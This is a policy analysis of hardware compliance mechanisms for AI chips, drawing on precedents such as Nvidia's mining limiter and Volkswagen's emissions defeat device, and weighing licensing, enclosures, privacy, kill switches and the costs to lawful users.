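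The RTX 3060's driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, checked for signs of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by about half. Nvidia began selling separate cards for miners at the same time (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia Limits RTX 3060 Hash Rate, Unveils New 'Cryptocurrency Mining Processor' Line*). The limiter restricted a legal activity for buyers who wanted one card for both games and mining. There were few mistakes for it to prevent, because people rarely mine Ethereum by accident.

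Nvidia undermined its own mining limiter on the RTX 3060 by mistake. The company had called the limiter a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware. In March 2021, within weeks of the card's launch, it gave developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked the full limiter. Two technology sites tested the driver and found that the card mined at full speed, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but people already had copies. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* described the limiter on that card as now almost irrelevant.

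A regulator would face the same problem if a chipmaker accidentally released signed firmware that lacked a compliance check. Secure boot would accept the firmware because its signature would be genuine, and an owner could keep that version by refusing all updates. Petrie and Aarne's licences name the oldest acceptable version, but they would end the faulty version's use only if it still checked licences.

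Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate" so that buyers could identify them, as Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti* reported. Cards already sold kept their full speed.

In September 2022 Ethereum changed to a system that needs no mining. The next month Nvidia released drivers that removed the limit, without mentioning this in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). In *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs*, PC Gamer tested an RTX 3080 Ti on a related currency and measured an increase from 75 million to 103 million hashes a second. TechPowerUp notes that some mining programs had already reached full speed without Nvidia's help.

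Nvidia could remove the limiter easily because it was in software. The limiter only had to detect one public algorithm that repeats the same calculation billions of times, yet miners got round it within about a year and a half. AI training would be harder to detect because it takes many forms and changes every year.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

In a modern diesel car, a computer runs the pollution controls. The driver doesn't have to do anything to comply with the emissions limits and can't break them by mistake. This also means the manufacturer alone decides whether the car complies.

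Volkswagen's software recognised government tests and turned the pollution controls on for them and off in ordinary driving, which improved the engine's performance. US law calls such software a defeat device. Two employees allegedly created it in 2006 after failing to design a diesel engine that would meet new US standards and still appeal to buyers, according to Good Morning America's report on the charges. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Volkswagen advertised them as good for the environment.

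The built-in system hid the violation for years. Laboratory tests couldn't reveal it because the software made the cars comply with the rules during those tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

Excess emissions alone would not have proved that anyone meant to cheat, because pollution controls wear out and US rules let manufacturers reduce them in some conditions, for instance to protect the engine from damage. The code was much stronger evidence because it checked for the conditions of an official test, and there was no lawful reason for it to do so. Someone had to work out how a test differs from ordinary driving, write that into the software, and make the pollution controls depend on it. In the earlier ranking of signals, the code belongs beside firmware whose only change is to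 disable a check.

The code showed that somebody intended to cheat, but prosecutors needed people and documents to establish who. An engineer, James Liang, pleaded guilty and admitted that he and others had planned the software as a way to cheat the tests, and a grand jury indicted six executives and employees. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat* lists the company's three felonies as obstruction of justice, conspiracy, and importing goods by means of false statements. Volkswagen paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and a civil settlement of $1.5 billion, a total of about $7,300 per car.

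An AI company could try the same trick by running harmless work whenever it recognised an inspection. Shavit's snapshots come at random times for this reason. If the company wrote software to detect them anyway, that software would be good evidence against it, as long as investigators could get a copy.

### What the cases share

In every case except the tachograph, the manufacturer determined whether the device enforced the rule. TP-Link shipped the forbidden setting, Nvidia released the wrong driver, DJI removed its own block, and Volkswagen wrote software to cheat emissions tests. Most proposals for AI chips treat the operator as the likely violator and rely on the chipmaker to write and sign the firmware. These cases suggest that regulators should audit the chipmaker's releases as carefully as the operator's logs. This applies especially to a company such as Google, which designs AI chips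 and trains its own models on them, and so could end up writing the firmware that checks its own conduct.

Outsiders usually found the failures. Roadside officers found manipulated tachographs, technology journalists tested Nvidia's driver, and university researchers caught Volkswagen. All of them could obtain the device and measure what it did without relying on its reports.

Compliance devices burdened honest users most when they blocked things the rule allowed. The FCC wanted to protect a few radio settings, but some router owners lost the ability to change any of their router's software. DJI's pilots could have official permission to fly and still have a drone that wouldn't start. In both cases, the loudest complaints came from people who had done nothing wrong, and the restrictions were eventually loosened.

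None of the five cases includes a count of the mistakes the device prevented. Offence figures do not record lorry drivers who heard the warning and stopped for a break, and DJI published no tally of blocked take-offs. Both devices plausibly prevented a great many accidental violations, but the evidence is mostly common sense. An AI chip could provide better evidence by logging each warning and whether the operator then stopped.

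### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

Evading a chip rule can be worth far more than tampering with a tachograph, which gains a driver some extra hours on the road. A smuggling group on the scale that prosecutors allege in the server case could afford to spend millions on defeating a check. Rohlf (2024), a security researcher, raises this objection to a more encouraging precedent, the iPhone's security chip. He accepts that it has largely withstood attack, but doubts that this is strong evidence about chips under export control, because an adversary would put far more effort into unlocking those than anyone puts into unlocking a phone.

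The world has several times as many leading AI chips as the 3.56 million vehicles that EU officers checked at the roadside in two years. But thousands of chips share a building, so one visit can cover far more than a roadside check can. A violator also needs many chips to train a large model, whereas a single lorry with a tired driver is dangerous. Rohlf warns that needing many chips is little obstacle if they all share one software flaw. The software driver that Nvidia released by mistake, for example, worked for anyone with the right card and a copy of the file.

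Inspectors have much better access to lorries than to exported chips. EU countries reported 60,040 officers involved in checks, compared with the ten extra employees expected under the Chip Security Act. About 36 per cent of the vehicles stopped at the roadside came from another country, and officers could examine them because they had driven onto local roads. An exported chip usually stays outside US jurisdiction. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler used a shell company in Malaysia to order 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Officers can stop a lorry without notice, which gives its owner no chance to prepare in this way.

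The violators also differ in what they can do. Most of the people who tampered with tachographs, routers or graphics cards were drivers, small firms and hobbyists. Volkswagen had far more money and engineers, and its scheme lasted about a decade. A government would have even more, and Rohlf expects it to extract the firmware and search it for flaws, try to steal the source code from the company that wrote it, and buy plenty of chips to practise on.

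Rohlf points out that it could also avoid the check by using chips without one. A company in China can buy an AI processor from Huawei, whereas a haulier can't lawfully put a new lorry on EU roads without a tachograph.

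## What do these features cost chipmakers and lawful users?

A compliance feature takes up space on a chip and makes the chip take longer to design. Lawful users may also get a slower machine, or one that sometimes stops when it shouldn't. Nobody knows how much of this they would accept. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that the burden becomes significant when it adds 1 to 2 per cent to costs in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations require the feature, or 20 per cent if senior leaders have committed to it. For a cluster of 10,000 chips at, say, $30,000 each, that would be $3 million to $6 million, $15 million and $60 million respectively.

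### Space on the chip and speed

Adding 10,000 authorisation blocks, which check licences, would increase an H100's transistor count by only about 0.5 per cent. Each block has 40,000 transistors, most of them in a circuit that checks digital signatures. That circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, with four transistors each.

Placing the blocks well is harder than finding room for them. Signals have to reach each part of a chip within a fixed time, and a block on a busy path could delay them. Petrie suggests using paths with time to spare, but accepts that thousands of blocks could complicate the layout. If designers put blocks only where it is convenient, an attacker might find a route through the chip that avoids them.

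The effect on speed is less certain. In the flexHEG design, everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through an interlock controlled by the guarantee processor. Ansari found no published answer on how much this would slow the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also lists cost and operational impact among questions that need more research.

Petrie and Aarne did estimate the cost of one part of the job, encrypting the traffic. They assume that each byte takes about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate, and compare this with the H100's peak of 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations a second. If *B* is the number of bytes a second, encryption would use this share of the chip's capacity:

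75 × B ÷ (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic | Gigabytes a second | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| To the wider network | 128 | 0.5% |
| Over the fast links between chips | 900 | 3% |
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 | 11% |

Encrypting only the data sent to the wider network would add little overhead, but encrypting all data between the chip and its memory would add more than 10 per cent. Petrie and Aarne consider an overhead of 5 per cent significant for a regulated feature.

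These are order-of-magnitude estimates of the work involved, and they leave out delay. Chips in a training run repeatedly wait for each other's results, so even a short delay on every message could slow the whole run. Special circuits can prepare most of the encryption before the data arrives, which would make the delay very short, but the H100's existing encryption does add some delay. Running the same training job with and without an interlock would measure the slowdown.

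Petrie and Aarne also describe a method that saves most of the computation by checking only some of the traffic. The sender attaches a code to every block of data, but only a random selection of the codes are genuine, and only the two chips can identify the genuine ones. If the receiver checks one block in 20, someone who alters 50 blocks has about an 8 per cent chance (0.95^50) of escaping detection. However, anyone who taps the cable can still read the data.

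Chipmakers have given up security for speed before. Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment, once protected against attackers who replaced the current contents of memory with older contents. According to *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on a forum for blockchain developers, Intel dropped that protection because it slowed the processor and few customers demanded high security. Regulators could not count on customers to demand high security for compliance features either, since customers would be paying for a check on themselves.

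### Heat and repairs

A sealed enclosure makes a chip harder to tamper with but also harder to cool. An Nvidia B200 chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat. If the enclosure wall sits between the chip and its cooler, the wall has to be thin and conduct heat very well. If the cooler is also inside the enclosure, air or liquid has to pass through the wall, and each opening could let in an attacker's tools. Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop at the wall. Both ideas still need testing.

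Sealed chips are also hard to repair. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one for every 1,850 chip-days. At that rate, an enclosure holding 72 chips would have an interruption about every 26 days. Some would need only a restart, but a technician would have to break the seal to replace a part.

A manufacturer could put spare chips inside and leave broken ones in place. This works best when every chip connects to a central switch, as in Nvidia's 72-chip racks. It is harder in the grids Google uses for its own AI chips, where one broken chip disrupts the routes between others.

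A larger enclosure is faster to deploy because the designer doesn't have to fit it closely around each chip model. The enclosure could even be the whole building, using the cameras it probably already has. But anyone who got through a large enclosure would reach many chips at once.

### How long it takes, and who would pay

Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for a built-in system includes one to four years for chipmakers to add the feature to all their leading designs. Once those designs are on sale, Petrie and Aarne expect the new chips to take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in leading AI development. The second figure comes from Epoch AI's data on the growth of Nvidia's installed computing power. If that growth slows, older chips will stay useful for longer and the wait will be longer too.

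CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years and that the feature would take four more years to spread, for a similar total of 5.5 to 8 years. Onni Aarne worked on both estimates, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* provides a partial check, saying that major design and manufacturing changes typically take two to three years from concept to validation, which falls within both development estimates.

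Adding parts to existing servers could be quicker. Petrie and Aarne think deployment could take two to four years if a modified network card or a firmware update is easy to integrate. They outline a $10 million to $100 million project to develop the parts, with tasks that total at least 50 to 90 person-years. Most of that work goes into the guarantee processor and software that records and checks what the chips do.

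That is small compared with the $500 million or more that CSIS gives as the cost of designing a leading AI chip. However, a chipmaker can recover its design costs from sales, while a compliance feature may bring in no revenue. *Can hardware save us from software*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that flexHEG projects received about $4 million from two funders in November 2024. It adds that no flexHEG project was active at the time of writing and that companies have weak incentives to adopt such hardware.

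### When a check can't be completed

A chip will eventually be unable to complete a required check because a network cable has broken or the licensing office is offline. If the chip is designed to stop when this happens (fail closed), lawful users are hurt during the outage. If it is designed to keep running (fail open), smugglers can avoid the check by unplugging the network.

A licence that lasts for a set period makes this choice less severe. Suppose each licence lasts 30 days and the operator tries to renew it on day 20. If the licensing office is offline that day, the operator has 10 days before the chips stop. But someone who diverts a chip just after a renewal can use it for up to 30 days.

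More generally, if a lawful operator renews an *L*-day licence on day *R*, it has *L* − *R* days of slack before the licence expires, and a diverted chip can be used for up to *L* days. The table shows both figures for different values of *L* and *R*.

| Licence length | Renewal | Lawful operator's slack | Longest use after diversion | Renewals per chip each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Day 5 | 2 days | 7 days | 73 |
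| 30 days | Day 20 | 10 days | 30 days | 18 |
| 30 days | Day 5 | 25 days | 30 days | 73 |
| 90 days | Day 60 | 30 days | 90 days | 6 |

Renewing a 30-day licence every five days gives an honest operator 25 days of slack without giving a smuggler any more time. It requires four times as many renewals, which is a small burden if software handles them but a large one if someone has to carry files to an offline site.

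In the table, a new licence replaces the old one. In Petrie's designs, it adds to the remaining allowance, so a chip renewed on day 20 would have 40 days left. Those designs also erase the allowance when the chip loses power. After a power cut, a lawful operator would need a new licence for every chip in the building before it could work, possibly while the network was still down. Petrie recommends emergency ways to deliver licences, such as satellite links or storage devices carried to the site.

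#### Sites without an internet connection

Some data centres stay offline to protect their secrets. Petrie and Aarne suggest that these sites could receive licences through a data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction, so nothing could leave by the same route.

A data diode alone would not work with Petrie's main authorisation block, because each block must send out a random number before it can receive a licence. Petrie puts this at roughly 10 kilobytes and acknowledges that secure sites may worry about leaks. The worry is reasonable, because an inspector can't tell a random number from an encrypted stolen secret.

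Petrie also describes a block that combines its identity number with a count of the licences it has used. The licensing office could work out the next number itself, so the chip would not have to send anything. The block would need about 2,000 bits of one-time memory to record daily licences for five years.

#### Chips that stop by mistake

Even a very reliable check will interrupt large jobs. Suppose each chip wrongly stops once in 100,000 days, or about once in 274 years. In a training job that needs 10,000 chips, the chance of at least one wrongful stop on a given day is

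1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 per cent. Over a 30-day run, the chance is about 95 per cent.

Large training jobs already stop often. At the rate Meta experienced, 10,000 chips would have about 5.4 interruptions a day. The wrongful stops would add 0.1 a day, or about 2 per cent. Developers regularly save their progress, so a stop usually means losing the work since the last save and the time it takes to restart.

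The increase stays this small only if the operator can restart or replace the chip as quickly as after an ordinary fault. If a regulator must first approve the restart, one wrongful stop could delay the job for days unless the operator has spare chips. The calculation also assumes that the chips fail independently. A mistake in a firmware update or a lapsed certificate at the licensing office could stop all 10,000 chips at once, and spares would not help.

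If the goal is to prevent accidents, a chip could keep running during an outage and display a warning (fail open), so lawful work would not stop. A regulator worried about smuggling would need the chip to eventually stop working (fail closed), or at least slow down.

### Fixed rules and updatable rules

A rule built into the chip's circuits is easier to protect than one in software, because nobody can replace it remotely and auditors need to examine it only once. But it also can't be updated when the law changes, and the export rules have changed repeatedly since 2023.

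Petrie's authorisation blocks have the licensing body's public key wired into them, which prevents anyone from loading the wrong key by accident. But if someone steals the matching private key, they can issue unlimited licences, and nobody can replace the public key in chips already sold. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage.

Losing the private key is just as serious. Keeping more copies makes loss less likely but theft more likely. The usual solution is to divide control of the key. If any three of five custodians can together sign a licence, the system still works after the loss of two custodians, and a thief would have to steal from three.

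Designers also have to decide how much a chip should be able to check. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, says flexible mechanisms could verify many activities with little extra work for each, but narrow ones might be technically easier and more desirable. A narrow mechanism might only count operations, while a flexible one, such as the guarantee processor, can run new checks devised after the buyer ordered the chip.

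The ability to update a chip's rules gives power to whoever signs the updates. A buyer might accept a limit on training size and later receive an update that bans a type of model. Requiring several signatures makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

A compromise would be to fix the type of rule and allow changes only to its numbers. For example, the chip's circuits could count operations and compare the total with a threshold, which the signatories could set anywhere between 10^25 and 10^27. Buyers would then know the strictest threshold they could face, but the regulator couldn't use those chips to enforce a different kind of rule, even if one became urgent.

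### Detailed records and privacy

A chip can prevent many mistakes without sending information outside the building. For example, it can warn the operator that a licence is about to expire and keep no permanent record. The loss of privacy comes mostly from letting a regulator see what the operator did.

The most useful record for a regulator would describe every calculation. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a chip might carry out 10 blocks of instructions a second, each taking about a kilobyte to describe. That comes to 26 gigabytes per chip in a 30-day month, or 260 terabytes for 10,000 chips. If 100,000 chips worked on one job, their combined record would grow by a gigabyte every second.

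Such a record could reveal how a company designs and trains its models, which is some of its most valuable information. Checking it by hand would also take skilled engineers a long time. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to limit what the regulator sees:

- **Sealed records.** The logs stay on site, like an aircraft's black box, and investigators open them only after an incident.
- **Delayed access.** The regulator sees the logs after a set period, when the company's methods are less valuable to competitors.
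- **Automatic checks.** The guarantee processor examines the logs and releases only a signed statement that the work followed the rule.

Automatic checks give the most privacy but are the least developed. Sealed records are much simpler and would suit a regulator who mainly wants evidence after something has gone wrong, though they would not reveal a violation that nobody suspected.

Regulators also have to decide whether to keep the check secret. If evaders know how a program classifies jobs, they can adjust a forbidden job until it passes, so Petrie and Aarne note that secrecy would help against companies that fear detection. But an honest company can't test a job against a secret rule before running it, and may not learn that the job looks suspicious until the chips stop, so a regulator who mainly wants to prevent mistakes should publish the check.

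### Kill switches and backdoors

In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. CSIS says the regulator cited claims from US experts that the chips could track their users' locations or be shut down remotely. The Trump administration had reversed a restriction on H20 sales only weeks earlier. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips had backdoors, and CSIS cites no technical evidence that they did.

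In an August 2025 Nvidia blog post, the company's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a kill switch would be a permanent weakness for hackers and hostile governments to exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He rejected the comparison some people had made with features for finding or erasing a lost phone, because phone owners choose and control those features.

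He also cited the Clipper chip, a US government project of the 1990s. According to CSIS, the National Security Agency backed a plan to put encryption in consumer devices, with keys the government could obtain. Foreign companies advertised their products as more private, and American companies lost sales.

Nvidia's argument is strongest against systems that let one organisation stop many chips. Operating licences allow this even without an "off" signal, because the licensing body can stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. Someone who stole the licensing keys could issue licences to smugglers, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys could eventually stop all the chips. Dividing the keys among several custodians makes both crimes harder but still possible.

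The argument is much weaker against a signed reply that shows where a chip is, because nobody can use the reply to stop the chip. This feature still calls for some caution, since critics cited by CSIS say that making a chip contact an outside server for any reason gives attackers another target.

Supporters of HEMs often answer the backdoor objection by proposing open designs that anyone can inspect. Inspection can help reveal hidden features, but a publicly documented kill switch can still disable the chip. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024), users of a trusted execution environment currently have to trust, among other things, that the design is secure, that the factory followed it, and that nobody copied the secret key during manufacture. Publishing the design lets outsiders check its security. Someone has to examine finished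 chips under a microscope to check that the factory followed the design, and neither step shows whether the factory kept a copy of the key.

Bellemare also quotes the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls a sealed security processor a "cop-chip". Doctorow points out that the owner can't be allowed to see or control it, since a criminal who took over the computer could then do the same. The owner therefore couldn't detect or stop the chip if someone turned it against them. The same risk applies to any mechanism that treats a chip's owner as a possible opponent, even one meant only for criminals.

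#### Designs for countries that distrust each other

Governments have particular reason to worry about hidden weaknesses. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention speculation that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They think physical defences would be even harder to check because the science behind them is less mature than cryptography.

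One proposal is for rival groups of countries to design the system together and justify each choice to one another. If that proved impossible, each group could build its own security processor to the same specification, and every chip would contain both. The chip would run only when the two processors agreed, so someone using a backdoor in one could not override a refusal by the other.

The second processor would add to the cost. Aarne and Petrie give the example of overhead rising from 5 to 10 per cent, which they think would not rule out the idea. Wrongful stops could also become more common, since a fault in either processor would halt the chip. Worse, either group could deliberately stop the other's chips by making its own processor disagree. Petrie and Aarne's technical report suggests three processors with a majority vote, which would keep the chip running if only one failed or misbehaved.

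Another proposal is for each group to build the enclosure for the other's chips, which would give both a good reason to make it strong. Aarne and Petrie would not have the groups build each other's guarantee processors, because the maker could hide a flaw that let the maker restrict its rival's chips.

### Buyers who go elsewhere

Foreign customers who object to these features may buy from another supplier. CSIS thinks companies in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit by offering chips that seem politically neutral, even if they were not technically better. It draws a comparison with the F-35 fighter jet, which Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying, partly because of concerns about US control through its software.

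The comparison supports the claim that buyers care about foreign control, but it doesn't show how many would switch suppliers. Those governments also worried about the F-35's rising cost. CSIS doesn't estimate lost chip sales or name a European or Israeli chip that could replace Nvidia's. A buyer who wants to train a large model may prefer a monitored Nvidia chip to a much slower unmonitored one.

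The risk of losing business is greater in China because Huawei already sells AI processors there. CSIS says Beijing has used earlier export controls to justify large investments in Chinese chipmakers such as Biren and Moore Threads. Compliance features would therefore strengthen an existing policy of replacing American chips, and it would be hard to tell how much of any lost business the features had caused.

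Nvidia's November 2026 decision to require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking service should provide better evidence. A researcher could compare those companies' later orders with those of similar companies that don't have to use the service. The requirement is too new for such a comparison to show anything yet.

CSIS would prefer to start with a voluntary scheme in which companies that accept verification get easier access to American chips. It also wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to review whether the features are feasible before Congress requires them. A voluntary scheme would probably drive away fewer buyers than a mandate. It would also attract mainly companies with nothing to hide, so it would be better suited to preventing mistakes than to catching smugglers.

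### Protection against mistakes and against states

Most of these costs increase with the skill of the opponent the designer plans for. The table compares three aims, using estimates from Petrie's 2024 firmware paper and from Petrie and Aarne.

| Aim | Protection | Estimated time | Main cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent mistakes | Firmware that warns the operator or checks a licence | 3 to 6 months for licensing firmware | Some wrong warnings or stops |
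| Detect tampering by companies that fear exposure | Seals, cameras and random inspections | 1 to 3 years | Slower repairs and visits from inspectors |
| Resist a state that attacks openly | New chips in enclosures that disable them if someone breaks in | 3.7 to 7.9 years for built-in hardware to become standard | Harder cooling, fewer repairs and the risk of losing working chips |

The times are not strictly comparable because the first is for writing the firmware, the second is for getting seals into use, and the third includes the years in which new chips replace old ones.

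Even the most expensive option might fail against a state. FIPS 140, the US standard for security hardware, has four levels, and in April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices rated at the highest level, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. They knew of no public break of those devices, although researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model. They still think states could probably defeat the best enclosures available, but they could not estimate the cost per device.

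AI chips raise further difficulties because they produce a lot of heat and chipmakers release new models quickly. Aarne and Petrie point out that competition encourages companies to shorten security testing and that most buyers can't judge the result. A design meant to resist states would need slow, open review by experts, but a warning for honest operators can be built on the security features that commercial chips already have.

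An enclosure strong enough to deter a state from tampering could also destroy its owner's chips by mistake. One of Petrie and Aarne's options sends a surge of current through the chip when sensors detect a break-in, and another burns it with a reactive material. If the sensors gave one false alarm per million chip-days, a data centre with 10,000 chips would lose three or four working chips a year, worth about $100,000 at $30,000 each. A large company could afford that, but it would be far too much to pay just to remind a technician to renew a licence.

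Lennart Heim, who helped develop the idea of monitoring AI through cloud providers, cautioned in a 2024 essay against expecting hardware mechanisms to solve every problem. He argued that proposals should begin with the risk they are meant to reduce and the assurance they must provide. For a domestic regulator worried about careless training runs, a cloud company's billing records may be enough. A government that exports chips only because they contain a strong lock has more at stake, because if someone later breaks the lock, the government can stop further sales but can't take back the chips already sold.
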